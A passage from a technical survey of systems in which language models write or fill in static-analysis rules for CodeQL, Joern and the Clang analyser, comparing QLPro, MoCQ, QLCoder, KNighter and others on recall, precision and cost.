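| Qwen 2.5 72B | 43% | 58% | 25% | 100% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 30% | 55% | too many technical failures | 100% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 32% | 35% | 15% | 65% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 30% | 35% | 15% | 53% |

The form beat direct queries by 15 and 25 percentage points on the two large models. Narasimhan suggests that the form turns the task from writing code into something closer to classification. The model picks from five types of query and fills in a few names, without having to fit them into an unfamiliar syntax. The breakdown for Qwen 72B is consistent with this. Correct answers rose from 7 to 15 out of 21 on tasks that only traced data, where the form has fields for a start and an end. Both designs scored 8 out of 18 on tasks that combined data flow with other conditions.

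But Narasimhan says the experiment cannot confirm this explanation. The form also had an advantage it might not have in practice, because Narasimhan wrote the tasks, and the program that translated the forms covered all 20 of them. A new kind of flaw might need a field that the form lacks.

The small models failed to produce a usable form in 35% to 47% of attempts, even though they could retry after an error. More than half of the valid forms were right, so much of the trouble was with the format. Narasimhan proposes software that forces the model's output to fit the form, but did not test it. The form's lead of 3 to 5 points on these models is only two or three answers out of 60, too few to mean much.

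The two designs also fail in different ways. Almost every direct query ran, including those from the small models, but most returned the wrong result. If a bad query matches nothing, its output looks the same as the output for a clean program, whereas an invalid form stops with an error that somebody will notice.

These percentages measure only agreement with the reference query, not how well the models detect flaws. The tasks were questions about code, such as which public methods a class has or how a parameter reaches a call, and some concerned security. The models date from 2024, and a current model may write Joern queries well enough to narrow the gap.

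### Ready-made tools

With tools, the model can look up a function, see what calls it and then decide what to trace, instead of settling on one search in advance. In Narasimhan's experiment, tools gave the lowest scores and, on Qwen 72B, used about eight times as many tokens on average as the form. Every task solved with tools was also solved with the form. Part of the gap may come from the scoring, because the model had to write up its answer as text. But a more lenient comparison raised Qwen 72B's score with tools only from 25% to 35%, still below direct queries.

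The more steps a run takes, the more likely it is to include an error. Qwen 72B averaged 4.8 steps per run. If each step is right 90% of the time and the steps are independent, a run of that length succeeds about 60% of the time. Eight of the model's 60 runs reached the ten-step limit without giving an answer.

A stronger model with better tools can do much more. *Bridging Code Property Graphs and Language Models for Program Analysis* (Lekssays, 2026) introduces codebadger, which gives a model ready-made Joern analyses. One traces data from sources to sinks, another looks for checks on the size of a buffer, and a third extracts a "slice", the part of a program that can influence a chosen line.

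Lekssays gave these tools to an agent running Claude Sonnet 4.5 and asked it to look for buffer errors in one file of libtiff, an image library. The agent noticed that the code calculated a memory address from a column offset without checking the offset against the image's width. It traced the offset to a structure that the caller controls, then wrote a program that triggered the error. A memory-error detector confirmed the overflow. The libtiff developers had already fixed it in a later version, and the attack failed with the fix in place. The agent also received a report of a flaw in the XML library libxml2 and wrote a patch close to the developers' own.

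These are case studies, without a count of failures or false alarms. In the libtiff case, the agent also knew which file to search and roughly what to look for. Even with the tools, the agent sometimes had to write its own queries, and Lekssays reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 still got some of them wrong.

The larger drawback for a repeatable audit is that the agent produces findings and a log of its requests, but no rule. A reviewer can rerun each logged request and get the same result, but can't predict from the log what the agent would do on the next version of the code, because the model chose each step after seeing the result of the previous one. To repeat the search without a model, somebody has to turn the finding into a rule.

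### A whole query

A model that writes the whole query can add a sanitizer, describe how data moves through an unusual library, or require several conditions at once. Hu, Jin and colleagues (2025) chose this option in *QLPro* because they found fixed query templates too limited for complex code. Like IRIS, QLPro first has a model label the functions in a Java project. It then pairs sources with sinks, and a model writes a separate CodeQL query for each pair. If a query doesn't compile, a second model uses the error message to suggest repairs until the query works or the system reaches a limit on attempts.

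Hu and colleagues noticed that a function's label could change depending on which other functions were in the same batch. QLPro therefore places each function in three different batches and takes a majority vote. If there were only two possible labels and each judgement were independently right with probability p, the majority would be right with probability 3p² − 2p³, which turns 80% into about 90%. However, votes from one model are not independent. Changing the batch can cancel out the influence of neighbouring functions, but if the model misinterprets what a function does, it will probably be wrong all three times.

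On ten projects with 62 known flaws, QLPro found 41 and CodeQL's standard queries found 24. Two instances of Claude 3.7 Sonnet working together produced queries that compiled for 91% of the 1,924 source-sink pairs, compared with 75% for a single instance. Hu and colleagues did not test the vote separately, so it's unclear how much it contributed. They also give no count of false alarms, which matters because a system that connects nearly 2,000 pairs could find many flaws just by raising many alerts.

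Nobody is likely to read almost 200 queries per project, and each could contain its own mistake. A single query for each kind of flaw would be far easier to check. The audit also doesn't search for the flows whose queries never compiled, which were 9% of the total, and an auditor should at least list those missing pairs in the report.

### A program in a general language

A model can also write the check as an ordinary program. KNighter, for example, writes checks in C for the Clang Static Analyzer, which follows possible paths through C and C++ programs. Wang, Li and colleagues point out that models have seen more C than CodeQL in training. A check written this way can also keep track of facts such as which memory the audited code has already released, so it can detect flaws that are hard to describe as a flow from source to sink.

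The reviewer then has to understand both the program and the engine it plugs into. According to Li, Jiang and colleagues, extending one of these checks often means writing more than 100 lines of C. They took checks that KNighter had made from 18 old fixes and ran them on 110 other known flaws, but the checks found none. Most looked for a few particular functions, such as the Linux kernel's `kfree`, and missed code that used different ones. A faulty C program can also crash the analyser, whereas a CodeQL query can only read its database. The reviewer would also have to make sure that the program gives the same result every time.

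### Matching the choice to the audit

Experts have usually already written a query for a known kind of flaw, but its labels may not fit the code. The invoice handler doesn't need labels from a model, because GitHub's lists cover Flask and MySQLdb. A model's labels become useful when an application has its own functions for reading files, running commands or cleaning input. Code-writing models can invent such functions too, so an audit of their code should have a model label sanitizers, which IRIS omits, as well as sources and sinks.

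A new kind of flaw has no existing query for the model to fill in. If the flaw is still a flow between two places, filling in a form may be enough. Otherwise the model has to write the query, perhaps using only a restricted part of the query language. MoCQ, the system from the first section that wrote rules for 12 kinds of flaw, shows the model only a reduced part of the language. LLMxCPG instead fine-tunes its own model.

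Every option takes expert time, but at different points. For a form, someone first has to design the fields and test the translation, which is worthwhile only if many rules have the same shape. A whole query takes little preparation but more review. Labels take the least preparation and review when a good query already exists.

A weaker model can do useful work if its task is small. In the original IRIS test, a model with 7 billion parameters found 52 flaws, nearly as many as GPT-4. But on average 95% of its alerts were false, compared with 85% for GPT-4, so someone needs time to sort through them. Strong models gain less from a small task. When Li, Jiang and colleagues replaced GPT-4 with the much newer GPT-5.4 inside IRIS, warnings fell from 801 to 443, but IRIS also found fewer of the 105 flaws, 33 instead of 43. GPT-5.4 found 60 with 117 warnings when it worked as an unconstrained agent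 in OpenAI's Codex. Claude Code, Anthropic's agent, found 82 with 275 warnings.

Those agents read the code and gave their own verdicts, so their results are not repeatable the way a rule's are. The results still suggest that confining a strong model to labels loses a lot of recall. An auditor could instead let the agent search freely, then have it write a rule for each confirmed flaw so that the checker can run those rules on every later version.

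## Generating a rule from several examples of one kind of flaw

A rule written from one confirmed flaw may match only close copies of it. Li, Yao and colleagues used a system called MoCQ to produce rules for 12 kinds of flaw, starting from several known examples of each kind. They collected 212 examples in all, from projects in C and C++, Java, PHP and JavaScript. For each example, Claude 3.7 Sonnet writes a query that finds it. The queries run on the checker Joern by default. The model then loosens the queries so that they match similar flaws, and merges them into one rule per kind.

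When Li and colleagues gave GPT-4o, a 2024 model, a real flaw and simply asked for a query that would find it, the model almost always failed. They tried three styles of prompt on seven combinations of checker and flaw, ten times each. Of the 210 queries, 16 ran without an error and one found the flaw. Two of the researchers then tried to repair the broken queries by hand, and often needed several hours to fix the syntax and structure of a single query.

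### Describing the query language to the model

Even models from 2026 can struggle with CodeQL's syntax, and *ARQ* gives limited training data as the likely reason. MoCQ compensates with a description of the query language, which it prepares once for each checker. A model reads the checker's documentation and extracts the grammar, for example that a Joern query begins with `cpg` and continues with steps separated by dots. People select the relevant files from the checker's source code, and a model summarises what each function in them does.

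A full description of either query language is too long to be useful, because Joern and CodeQL each have thousands of functions. MoCQ therefore shows a model some existing queries and has it choose the functions that a rule writer is likely to need. This removed 48% of Joern's functions and 55% of CodeQL's. Little was lost, since 45 of the 50 removed Joern functions that Li and colleagues checked only duplicated what the remaining ones could do. But when they removed another 10% at random, many queries that had worked before could no longer be written. When they supplied the full language instead, generation took much longer and often reached the limit on attempts without producing a valid query.

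Without any description of the language, MoCQ succeeded on only 9.9% of the 212 examples, compared with 77.4% for the complete system.

### Repairing a query for prototype pollution

Li and colleagues use prototype pollution, the JavaScript flaw mentioned earlier, to show how a query goes wrong. A small function is enough to illustrate the flaw:

```js
function saveSetting(settings, group, name, value) {
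  settings[group][name] = value;
}
```

In JavaScript, `settings["__proto__"]` is normally the object that all ordinary objects inherit from. An attacker who can choose `__proto__` as the group, `isAdmin` as the name and `true` as the value can therefore make `isAdmin` true on almost every object in the program. If the program later checks `user.isAdmin`, every user may pass the check.

Before writing a query, the model breaks the task into smaller ones. For prototype pollution, it has to find the places where the program changes a property of an object, determine whether user input can affect the property's name, inspect the name, and look for sanitizers. A simplified first attempt, without the sanitizers, might be:

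```scala
def writes = cpg.call.nameExact("assignment")
def names  = writes.argument(1).isCall.argument(1).isCall.argument(2)
def source = cpg.call.code("req\\.body.*")
names.reachableByFlows(source).p
```

The first line is meant to find assignments, and the second picks out the name in the first pair of brackets, here `group`. The last line searches for a path from user input to that name.

The query has two mistakes. In the first, which Li and colleagues describe, the model searched for `assignment`, but Joern's name for the operation is `<operator>.assignment`. For the second, suppose the model looked for user input only in `req.body`, where some web frameworks put request data. The query would miss the input to `saveSetting`, which belongs to a library and receives its input through its parameters.

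MoCQ puts each attempt through three checks and returns the errors to the model:

- **Syntax.** The query has to follow the language's grammar. Joern's own error messages are often vague about the location, so Li and colleagues modified the checker to report which grammar rule the query broke.
- **Execution.** The query has to run without undefined variables, mismatched types or misused functions. If a name is wrong, MoCQ searches its description of the language for similar ones. This is how it arrives at `<operator>.assignment`.
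- **Meaning.** The query has to find the known flaw when Joern runs it on the project that contains it.

For the third check, a bare "not found" would give the model little to work with. MoCQ therefore divides the query into blocks B₁, …, Bₙ and records a state after each one:

```
Sⱼ = { variable = its value after block j, for every variable defined so far }
```

In a large project, these lists could contain thousands of entries, so MoCQ keeps only those that concern the known flaw. For `saveSetting`, the model would see something like this:

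| | First attempt | Name corrected | Source corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| `writes` | empty | `settings[group][name] = value` | `settings[group][name] = value` |
| `names` | empty | `group` | `group` |
| `source` | empty | empty | the parameters of `saveSetting` |
| Result | no alert | no alert | alert |

The first two attempts produce the same result but have different states. After the first repair, `writes` and `names` contain what they should, so the remaining mistake must be in `source`. Replacing the search on the third line with `cpg.method.parameter` fixes it.

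When Li and colleagues removed one of the three kinds of feedback, MoCQ succeeded on only 3 to 11 of the 212 examples (1.4% to 5.2%), depending on which kind they removed. Removing one kind of feedback did more harm than removing the whole description of the language, probably because a query has to pass all three checks, and the model can still learn some of the language from error messages. The feedback also mattered more than the choice of model. With the complete system, GPT-4o wrote working queries for 67 examples, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote them for 123.

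A later experiment by some of the same researchers supports the same conclusion. In *ARQ*, models refine CodeQL's rules using small test programs. The system runs each program to see whether the flaw occurs, then compares the outcome with CodeQL's. Without this feedback, the models could still check that their rules compiled, but the edited rules found fewer flaws than the originals in five of six set-ups. On one benchmark, GPT-5.4's versions found 546 flaws, compared with 5,110 for the originals, almost entirely because its edit to the rule for memory that is never freed stopped that rule from finding anything. The transcripts show models changing sound rules to fix weaknesses they had invented.

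### What the queries cost

MoCQ handled 164 of the 212 examples, or 77.4%. It wrote new queries for 123 of them and caught the other 41 with queries it had already written for other examples. The model needed 11.8 iterations on average. Model charges were $36 per kind of flaw, or about $432 for all 12 kinds, which works out to $2.60 per example handled.

The 61.5 hours of generation average about five hours per kind. According to their change histories, the expert rules took from two days, for SQL injection in PHP, to seven weeks, for prototype pollution, to develop. Those are calendar periods, which may include idle weeks and leave out work done before the first recorded version. MoCQ's hours also exclude the time people spent preparing the description of the language.

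Joern did not correctly connect a reference to a JavaScript function with the function's definition, but both the models and human experts tended to write queries that assumed it did. Li and colleagues therefore changed Joern to make this connection. An auditor who wants to reuse such rules may need the changed version.

### From one example to a whole kind

A query that finds its example may also match a lot of harmless code in the same project. MoCQ uses the recorded states again to show the model which block let each false alarm through, and the model then tightens that block. Some false alarms remain because they depend on combinations of conditions that the checker cannot follow.

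The query may also be too narrow. MoCQ looks for signs that the query describes one program instead of a kind of flaw, such as a variable name that appears only in the example, or a long chain of syntax-tree nodes that mirrors the example's layout. For `saveSetting`, a query that required the variable to be called `settings` would find the example and almost nothing else. When MoCQ finds such signs, it has the model state what the query is meant to detect and write a more general version.

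An earlier version of the experiment, which covered seven kinds of flaw in PHP and JavaScript, shows how much each step contributed. The full method had an average F1 of 0.51 on unseen projects. Without the removal of false alarms, the average fell to 0.30, although the rules found the same number of real flaws. Without generalisation, it fell to 0.29, and the rules no longer recognised many of the operations that only MoCQ's rules had recognised.

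That version also gives an idea of how many examples an auditor would need. Li and colleagues added projects one at a time until the F1 levelled off, which took between 5 and 18 examples depending on the kind of flaw. Cross-site scripting in JavaScript, where an attacker gets a page to run their script, needed 6, while prototype pollution needed 14. That many examples may be hard to find for a kind of flaw that has only just appeared.

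Finally, the model merges the queries for each kind of flaw into one rule, and MoCQ checks that the rule still finds the examples. Merging mainly saves time, because queries for the same kind repeat much of the same work. The merged rules scanned the test projects in 21.6 hours. The separate queries had used 148 hours when Li and colleagues stopped counting, and the queries for four of the 12 kinds still had not finished after 24 hours per kind.

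### Model-written and expert rules compared

Flaws in the same project often resemble each other, so a rule could do well on a test because it was generated from a near-copy of a test flaw. Li and colleagues therefore used each project either to generate rules or to test them, but not both. The test projects contained 343 known flaws. For comparison, the researchers also ran expert rules from Joern's collection and from research publications, using the most effective rule where several existed for one kind of flaw.

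| Rules | Flaws found | False alarms | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model-written | 269 | 197 | 78% | 58% | 0.67 |
| Expert | 222 | 184 | 65% | 55% | 0.59 |
| Both together | 292 | 229 | 85% | 56% | 0.68 |

The model-written and expert rules had 199 flaws in common. Another 70 came only from the model-written rules and 23 only from the expert rules, so an auditor with access to both sets has good reason to run both.

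The false alarms overlap even more. If the combined figure pools the alerts, 152 of the 197 false alarms from the model-written rules also came from the expert rules. Both sets run on Joern, and some of these alerts probably come from how Joern approximates data flow, which rewording the rules would not change. Others may be real flaws missing from the list.

The result is strong evidence that a model can match published expert rules on unfamiliar projects, but weaker evidence that it can match an expert, because nobody gave an expert the same 212 examples and asked for new rules. The test flaws were also all public, so Claude may have read about some of them in training, even though the data was divided by project.

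The model-written rules contained 46 patterns that the expert rules lacked. Li and colleagues count an operation as a new pattern if the expert rules do not recognise it, for example a function that passes on tainted data or a new way to cause harm. One such operation is `Object.assign`, which copies all the properties of one object to another. The library es2015-proxy used it in a function that merges options:

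```js
Object.assign(target[key], source[key]);
```

If `key` is `__proto__`, this line pollutes the prototype just as `saveSetting` does. But it contains no assignment operator, so the repaired query above would miss it. The expert rule also missed it. Other new patterns include `Reflect.set`, which changes a property through a function call, and PHP's `in_array`, which by default compares values loosely and so treats some different values as equal.

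Li and colleagues then scanned the latest versions of 42 actively maintained projects that had not been used to generate or test the rules. They checked the alerts by hand and confirmed 25 previously unknown vulnerabilities, including the one in es2015-proxy. Memorization of published reports can't explain these findings.

A model can also add patterns to an expert's rule. In the earlier version of the experiment, MoCQ revised the expert rule for prototype pollution in about an hour, and the revised rule found three flaws that the original had missed. An auditor who already has a good rule may do better to have the model revise it than write a new one.

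### Alerts missing from the list of known flaws

MoCQ counts every alert that doesn't match a known flaw as a false alarm. Li and colleagues tried to list all the known flaws in each project, and argue that an unlisted alert is far more likely to be false than real because most code is harmless. That is reasonable for a single alert, but among hundreds of alerts a few are probably real.

If the test uses the same convention, the reported precision is too low. Suppose u of the unlisted alerts are real. Then

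```
reported precision = 269 / 466 = 58%
actual precision   = (269 + u) / 466
```

With u = 20, the actual precision would be 62%. The precision of the expert rules would also need correcting, though not necessarily by the same amount.

If a query finds a real but unlisted flaw during rule generation, the convention counts it as a false alarm, and MoCQ prompts the model to exclude it. The rule may then miss similar flaws in every project it checks. The published figures could hide this loss, because the rule's reported precision rises when it stops reporting unlisted flaws in the test projects.

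Melo, Duarte and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evolving Static Analysis via LLM Pseudo-Labeling*, measured a related error. In their system, SESAA, one model writes Joern rules and a second model, the critic, judges the alerts. The rule writer then changes the rules to remove alerts that the critic judged false. They tested SESAA on a benchmark, and neither model had access to the correct answers. Over eight runs, the rule writer removed 665 alerts that the critic had judged false, but 97 of them (15%) were real flaws. The rate for MoCQ could be higher, because its convention involves no judgement, or lower, because real projects contain far fewer flaws than the benchmark, where more than a third of the files are vulnerable.

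MoCQ could use the same kind of critic, and Li and colleagues suggest something similar as future work. They also suggest giving the model repaired versions of known flaws as examples of code that the rule should not match. A repaired version is a much safer negative example than an unlisted alert, at least for that flaw. *ARQ* goes further and runs its test programs under tools that detect memory errors, so the flaws it reports have actually occurred. A run without an error still does not prove that the program is safe.

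### Where the figures are weaker

The F1 scores published with the current ablations do not match the detection counts. The reported average for the complete system is 0.51, but the totals in the table above give 0.67. Averaging over the 12 kinds of flaw can give a lower score than pooling the counts, because kinds with few flaws weigh as much as kinds with many, but this does not explain a mismatch within a single kind. For use-after-free, where a program uses memory it has already released, the reported F1 is 0.53, while the counts imply about 0.79.

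In the earlier version, the published score matched the detection counts. The rule for prototype pollution found 10 of 11 flaws and raised 8 false alarms, which gives the published score of 20/29 = 0.69. The current detection counts also add up across languages. The errors are therefore more likely to be in the ablation scores than in the detection totals, so the ablation scores are not a reliable measure of how well the rules work.

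The choice of checker matters more. Li and colleagues repeated the experiment with CodeQL on the three language groups other than PHP, which CodeQL does not support.

| | Joern | CodeQL |
|---|---|---|
| Examples handled, of 182 | 141 (77%) | 97 (53%) |
| Test flaws found, of 297 | 236 (79%) | 172 (58%) |
| False alarms | 147 | 319 |
| Precision | 62% | 35% |

Most of the CodeQL rules' missed flaws and false alarms were in Java, where they found 55 of 132 flaws and raised 256 false alarms, a precision of 18%. In the other languages, they found 117 of 165 flaws and raised only 63 false alarms. The Joern rules must have found at least 71 of the Java flaws, because they found 236 flaws in total and only 165 were in other languages.

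Li and colleagues attribute part of the difference to CodeQL's more complex language. With fewer working queries, there were fewer chances to remove false alarms. The rules still found more of the 132 Java flaws than CodeQL's own queries did in the re-test of IRIS described earlier, with about as many false alarms, but IRIS found even more. For Java, a good expert-written query with labels from a model may therefore be a better starting point than a new query, at least with a model of this age.

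Newer models need less help with the language. Melo and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 write Joern rules from scratch, without labelled examples, and used Claude Opus 4.8 as the critic. On the OWASP Benchmark for Python, a set of 1,230 small test cases, the rules reached a mean F1 of 0.742 over eight runs, with a precision of 78% and a recall of 73%. Without the critic, the mean F1 was 0.713, a difference that could be due to chance. When a model wrote the rules in a single turn with access to the correct answers, its best F1 across nine configurations was 0.69.

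These scores are higher than MoCQ's 0.67, but the test was easier. A rule set that flagged every file would score 0.54, because 452 of the 1,230 cases are vulnerable. The cases are also synthetic, and SESAA developed its rules on the same files used to score them, though without access to the answers. In a small pilot by Melo and colleagues on real Python projects, an agent wrote rules from versions of the code that predated the known vulnerabilities. Those rules caught 10 of 19 CVEs in the later versions.

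Each run of SESAA also cost hundreds of dollars in model charges, compared with $36 for one of MoCQ's rules, although a run covered 14 kinds of flaw. When a kind of flaw has a dozen good examples, MoCQ has the advantage that every query must find at least one real flaw before it enters the rule. SESAA can start without such examples, but its rules then depend on what a model classifies as vulnerable.

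## Generating a rule from one known flaw and its fix

A new kind of flaw may have only one public example, but that example often comes with a fix. Wu and colleagues collected high-severity CVEs from 2022 to 2026, and traced and validated fixes for 2,662 of the 5,902 that concerned open-source software. A model can write a rule from such a fix, and a program can then test the rule on the code before and after the fix.

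### The flawed-and-fixed test

The flawed and fixed versions of the code are almost identical, and the developers who fixed the flaw have in effect labelled them. A correct rule should raise an alert on the flawed version and none on the fixed one, so nobody has to judge individual alerts. This test rejects rules that match nothing as well as rules that match everything.

QLCoder, in which an agent writes a CodeQL query for a single CVE, turns this idea into three conditions. Let G_vuln and G_fixed be the data-flow graphs of the two versions, and let ΔV be the nodes that belong to code the fix changed. ⟦Q⟧(G) stands for all the paths that query Q reports on graph G. Wang, Li and colleagues count a query as successful if:

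```
1. Q compiles and runs without errors
2. some path π in ⟦Q⟧(G_vuln) has π ∩ ΔV ≠ ∅
3. every path π in ⟦Q⟧(G_fixed) has π ∩ ΔV = ∅
```

The second condition is that the rule reports at least one path in the flawed version that runs through the code the fix changes. The third is that it reports no such path in the fixed version. The invoice rule passes because it reported a path through lines that the fix changed and gave no alert on the repaired handler.

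Paths that avoid the patched code don't count, so a query can pass while raising false alarms elsewhere in the project. The test also depends on the fix being complete. If a fix removed only part of the flaw, the third condition would favor rules that miss the rest.

The test also does not require the rule to work on any other program, so a rule can pass while overfitting to a single case. Suppose the invoice rule also required the surrounding function to be called `show_invoice`. It would still meet all three conditions, but it would miss the same mistake in every function with another name.

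### From an XML flaw to a query

Wang and colleagues illustrate the method with CVE-2025-27136, a flaw in LocalS3, a storage service written in Java. To create a storage bucket, a user sends the service an XML document. Such a document can begin with a document type definition (DTD), which can tell the parser to load content from another file or web address. LocalS3 accepted these definitions, so an attacker could make the server fetch resources that were closed to outsiders. In simplified form, the code is:

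```java
// CreateBucketController.java
InputStream body = new ByteBufInputStream(request.getBody());
XmlMapper mapper = serviceFactory.getInstance(XmlMapper.class);
mapper.readValue(body, CreateBucketConf.class);

// LocalS3.java
XMLInputFactory input = new WstxInputFactory();
input.setProperty(SUPPORT_DTD, false);          // added by the fix
XmlMapper mapper = new XmlMapper(new XmlFactory(input));
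serviceFactory.register(XmlMapper.class, () -> mapper);
```

The fix changes the parser's settings and leaves the data alone. A query that only followed the request body to `readValue` would report the same path in both versions, and that path would never enter `LocalS3.java`, where the fix is. The query therefore also has to connect the parser's configuration in one file with its use in the other. It has four parts:

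| Part | What it matches |
|---|---|
| Source | a call to `getBody` on a web request |
| Sink | the first argument of `readValue` on an `XmlMapper` |
| Extra taint steps | connections missing from CodeQL's own data flow, such as the registration of the parser with `serviceFactory` |
| Sanitizer | a call to `setProperty` that sets `SUPPORT_DTD` to false |

The extra taint steps take up more than 40 lines. A configuration called `HttpXxeFlowConfig` combines the parts. The rest of the query has the same form as the CodeQL version of the invoice rule. It passes the configuration to CodeQL's taint tracking and selects every path from a source to a sink.

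The query reports a path from the request to the parser in the flawed version, but raises no alert on the fixed version because it detects the new `setProperty` call.

The query's sink and sanitizer would be useful in other projects because they describe widely used Java libraries, but the extra step through `serviceFactory` is specific to how LocalS3 shares its parser. The version of the query in Wang and colleagues' overview also has a condition called `isCreateBucketVulnerability`. Judging by its name, this condition limits alerts to bucket creation. If so, that version would miss the same mistake in any other type of request.

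### Ten rounds of feedback

QLCoder runs on Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4. In each round, the agent can make up to 50 tool calls before it submits a query. One tool is CodeQL's language server, a program that suggests completions and flags errors in a code editor. The agent can use it to check whether a function exists before using that function in a query. *DNA* (2026), which describes another system that turns CVE information and fixes into CodeQL queries, also identifies invented names as a key cause of failure.

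The other tool is a searchable store of CodeQL's documentation, sample queries, descriptions of weaknesses, notes on the CVE and its fix, and pieces of the project's syntax tree. The agent looks up what it needs, so the prompt can stay short.

At the end of the round, an ordinary program compiles the query, runs it on both versions and writes a report. One sample report, from an eighth round, lists 28 results in the flawed version and 20 in the fixed one. The query had found two of the three target methods but still flagged one of them after the fix, so it met the second condition but not the third. The agent next had to work out what the fix had made safe.

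The next round starts a fresh conversation that contains the last query and the report. Wang and colleagues found that keeping the whole history made the agent less effective. They also tried letting the agent run queries at any time, but it overused this slow operation. The loop ends when a query meets all three conditions or after ten rounds.

### Results on 176 vulnerabilities

Wang and colleagues tested QLCoder on 176 CVEs from 111 Java projects. It produced a query that compiled for 99.4% of the CVEs, but a query that met all three conditions for 94 of them (53.4%). CodeQL's syntax was therefore no longer the main obstacle.

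QLCoder succeeded on 57.7% of the 111 CVEs from before 2025 and 46.2% of the 65 from 2025. The model's training data ended in March 2025, so it may have included the older flaws and their fixes. But the two groups also contain different kinds of flaw. Path traversal, cross-site scripting, code injection and command injection account for 104 of the older CVEs but only 12 of the newer ones. QLCoder succeeded on 59% of CVEs of these four kinds and 43% of the rest. Applying those two rates to each group's mix of flaws gives almost exactly the same gap between old and new. However, nearly all the CVEs of other kinds date from 2025, so the data can't show whether they were harder because of their kind or because they weren't in the training data.

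An average attempt took 62 minutes and cost $2.90 in model charges. Including failed attempts, each successful query cost about $5.40. These figures exclude the work Wang and colleagues did beforehand to remove unrelated files from the fixes by hand.

They also removed parts of the system and repeated the test on 20 of the CVEs:

| Set-up | Found the flaw | Met all three conditions |
|---|---|---|
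| Complete QLCoder | 16 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| Without the language server | 11 | 5 |
| Without documentation and sample queries | 11 | 4 |
| Without pieces of the syntax tree | 16 | 5 |
| Claude Code with feedback but no extra tools | 11 | 2 |

With feedback alone, the agent found the flaw in more than half of the cases but could rarely tell it from its fix. Without the syntax tree, the agent found just as many flaws but distinguished only half as many from their fixes. With 20 CVEs, the differences between the reduced versions are too small to rank the tools.

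Newer agents do better on this kind of test, but a rule that passes it can still fail others. In CheckerBench, the benchmark from the first section, fewer than half of the rules that distinguished the flawed version from the fixed one also passed the remaining tests.

### What the F1 of 0.70 measures

QLCoder's queries had an average F1 of 0.70 on 130 of the CVEs, compared with 0.07 for CodeQL's own queries and 0.05 for IRIS, which adds model-written labels to CodeQL's queries. Wang and colleagues calculate the two components for each query on the flawed version:

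```
recall(Q)    = 1 if any reported path passes through the patched code, otherwise 0
precision(Q) = reported paths through the patched code / all reported paths
```

QLCoder was given the description and fix of the same CVE its query was scored on, while the CodeQL and IRIS queries have to cover a whole kind of flaw. If one of those broader queries found another real vulnerability elsewhere in the project, the formula would count it as a false alarm. The overfitted rule for `show_invoice` would get a perfect score on the invoice handler.

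The score therefore shows only how well an agent can describe a flaw it already knows about. Measuring how the query would do on new code would require a held-out test like the one for MoCQ. The score also leaves out the fixed version, so a query can have a precision of 100% and still fail the flawed-and-fixed test, as one did for a flaw in the handling of upper and lower case.

A narrow query can still be useful in the project it came from. Wang and colleagues suggest running it on every later version, so that developers notice if the flaw returns.

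They also ran one of the queries on other projects and reported two previously unknown bugs in different repositories, so at least one query works beyond its original case. But they do not report how many queries they tried, how many projects they scanned or how many false alarms they got, so the success rate is unknown.

### Rules from Linux kernel fixes

*KNighter* (Yang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) provides much more evidence about reuse. It generates each rule, a small program for the Clang Static Analyzer, from one fix to the Linux kernel. One example concerns `devm_kzalloc`, a function that reserves memory for a device driver and returns a null pointer if it fails. A driver had used the result without checking for null, which could crash the system, and the fix added the check.

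The model turned this into a rule that marks each pointer returned by `devm_kzalloc` as unchecked, removes the mark once the code tests the pointer, and raises an alert if the code uses the pointer while it is still marked. The rule also tracks copies of the pointer. It found three new vulnerabilities in the kernel, where the function's name appears more than 7,000 times.

A more general rule would cover every function that can return a null pointer. To write it, a model would first have to identify all those functions, and would be more likely to get the rule wrong, so Yang and colleagues chose narrow rules.

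Their flawed-and-fixed test is looser than QLCoder's. It counts the alerts in the files affected by the fix:

```
valid if   alerts before the fix > alerts after the fix
and        alerts after the fix < 50
```

The model produced a valid rule for 39 of 61 fixes, at an average cost of $0.24 per fix. Of the 273 failed attempts, 173 produced a rule that raised no alert on either version of the code, and 34 produced one that flagged both. Most of the others did not compile.

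KNighter then ran the valid rules on the whole kernel and had a model revise those that seemed to raise too many false alarms. This left 37 rules, 16 of which raised no alerts. A model filtered the alerts from the other 21 and kept 90. Yang and colleagues confirmed 61 of these as real, a precision of 68%.

The 68% precision depends heavily on using a model to filter the alerts, and would likely be much lower without it. In a separate sample of 79 alerts from the 39 valid rules, only 7 were real. The filter kept all 7 and removed 50 of the 72 false alarms.

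Nevertheless, these rules and those from another 100 fixes for null-pointer errors found 92 previously unknown kernel bugs, which had been in the code for 4.3 years on average. Developers confirmed 77 of them, and 16 received CVE numbers. Smatch, a checker with expert-written rules for the kernel, found none of the confirmed bugs.

### The same method on other projects

KNighter did much worse when other researchers tried it outside the kernel. In *Automated Static Vulnerability Detection via a Holistic Neuro-symbolic Approach* (2025), a version of the MoCQ paper, Li, Yao and colleagues gave KNighter the 74 C and C++ examples that MoCQ had learned from. It produced valid rules for 28 of them. On the test projects, those rules found 57 of 138 known flaws and raised 16 false alarms, while MoCQ's rules found 108 flaws and raised 26 false alarms.

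Li and colleagues explain that KNighter's rules often relied on the exact names in their examples, so they failed when another project used different ones. That is consistent with the re-test described earlier, in which KNighter's rules found none of the flaws. But Li and colleagues don't measure how much of the gap comes from names. KNighter also analyses one function at a time, and it started with fewer working rules than MoCQ, which had handled 57 of the same 74 examples.

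The results in the kernel and elsewhere are compatible, because a rule about `devm_kzalloc` is useful in a project with thousands of uses of that function and useless in one with none. For an auditor of generated code, a rule about a popular library is likewise more useful than a rule about a function that one model invented for one application.

### A fix shows what changed, not why

Removing exact names doesn't help if the model has misunderstood the flaw. Yi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Compilation Feedback*, examine a KNighter rule for a display driver in the kernel. The driver went through an array of N links and also read the next link each time:

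```c
for (i = 0; i < N; ++i) {        // the fix changes N to N - 1
    primary   = links[i];
    secondary = links[i + 1];
}
```

When i reaches N − 1, the second line in the loop reads past the end of the array. The fix stops the loop one step earlier. KNighter's rule flagged both versions because it checked only whether an `if` protected the access to `i + 1`. It did not account for the loop's limit, which can also make the access safe.

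Yi and colleagues' system, SemWeaver, gives the model information that the Clang analyser has already computed, such as the control-flow graph. With this information, the model rewrote the rule to compare the largest possible index with the length of the array, N. If a loop runs while i < B, the largest value of i + 1 is B, so the access is safe only if B < N. The flawed version has B = N and the fixed version has B = N − 1.

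They then tested both rules on 114 small programs with different names, array sizes and ways of writing the loop. The new rule was right on all 114, and KNighter's on 56. This is a harder test than a single pair of versions, although all the programs contain the same basic pattern.

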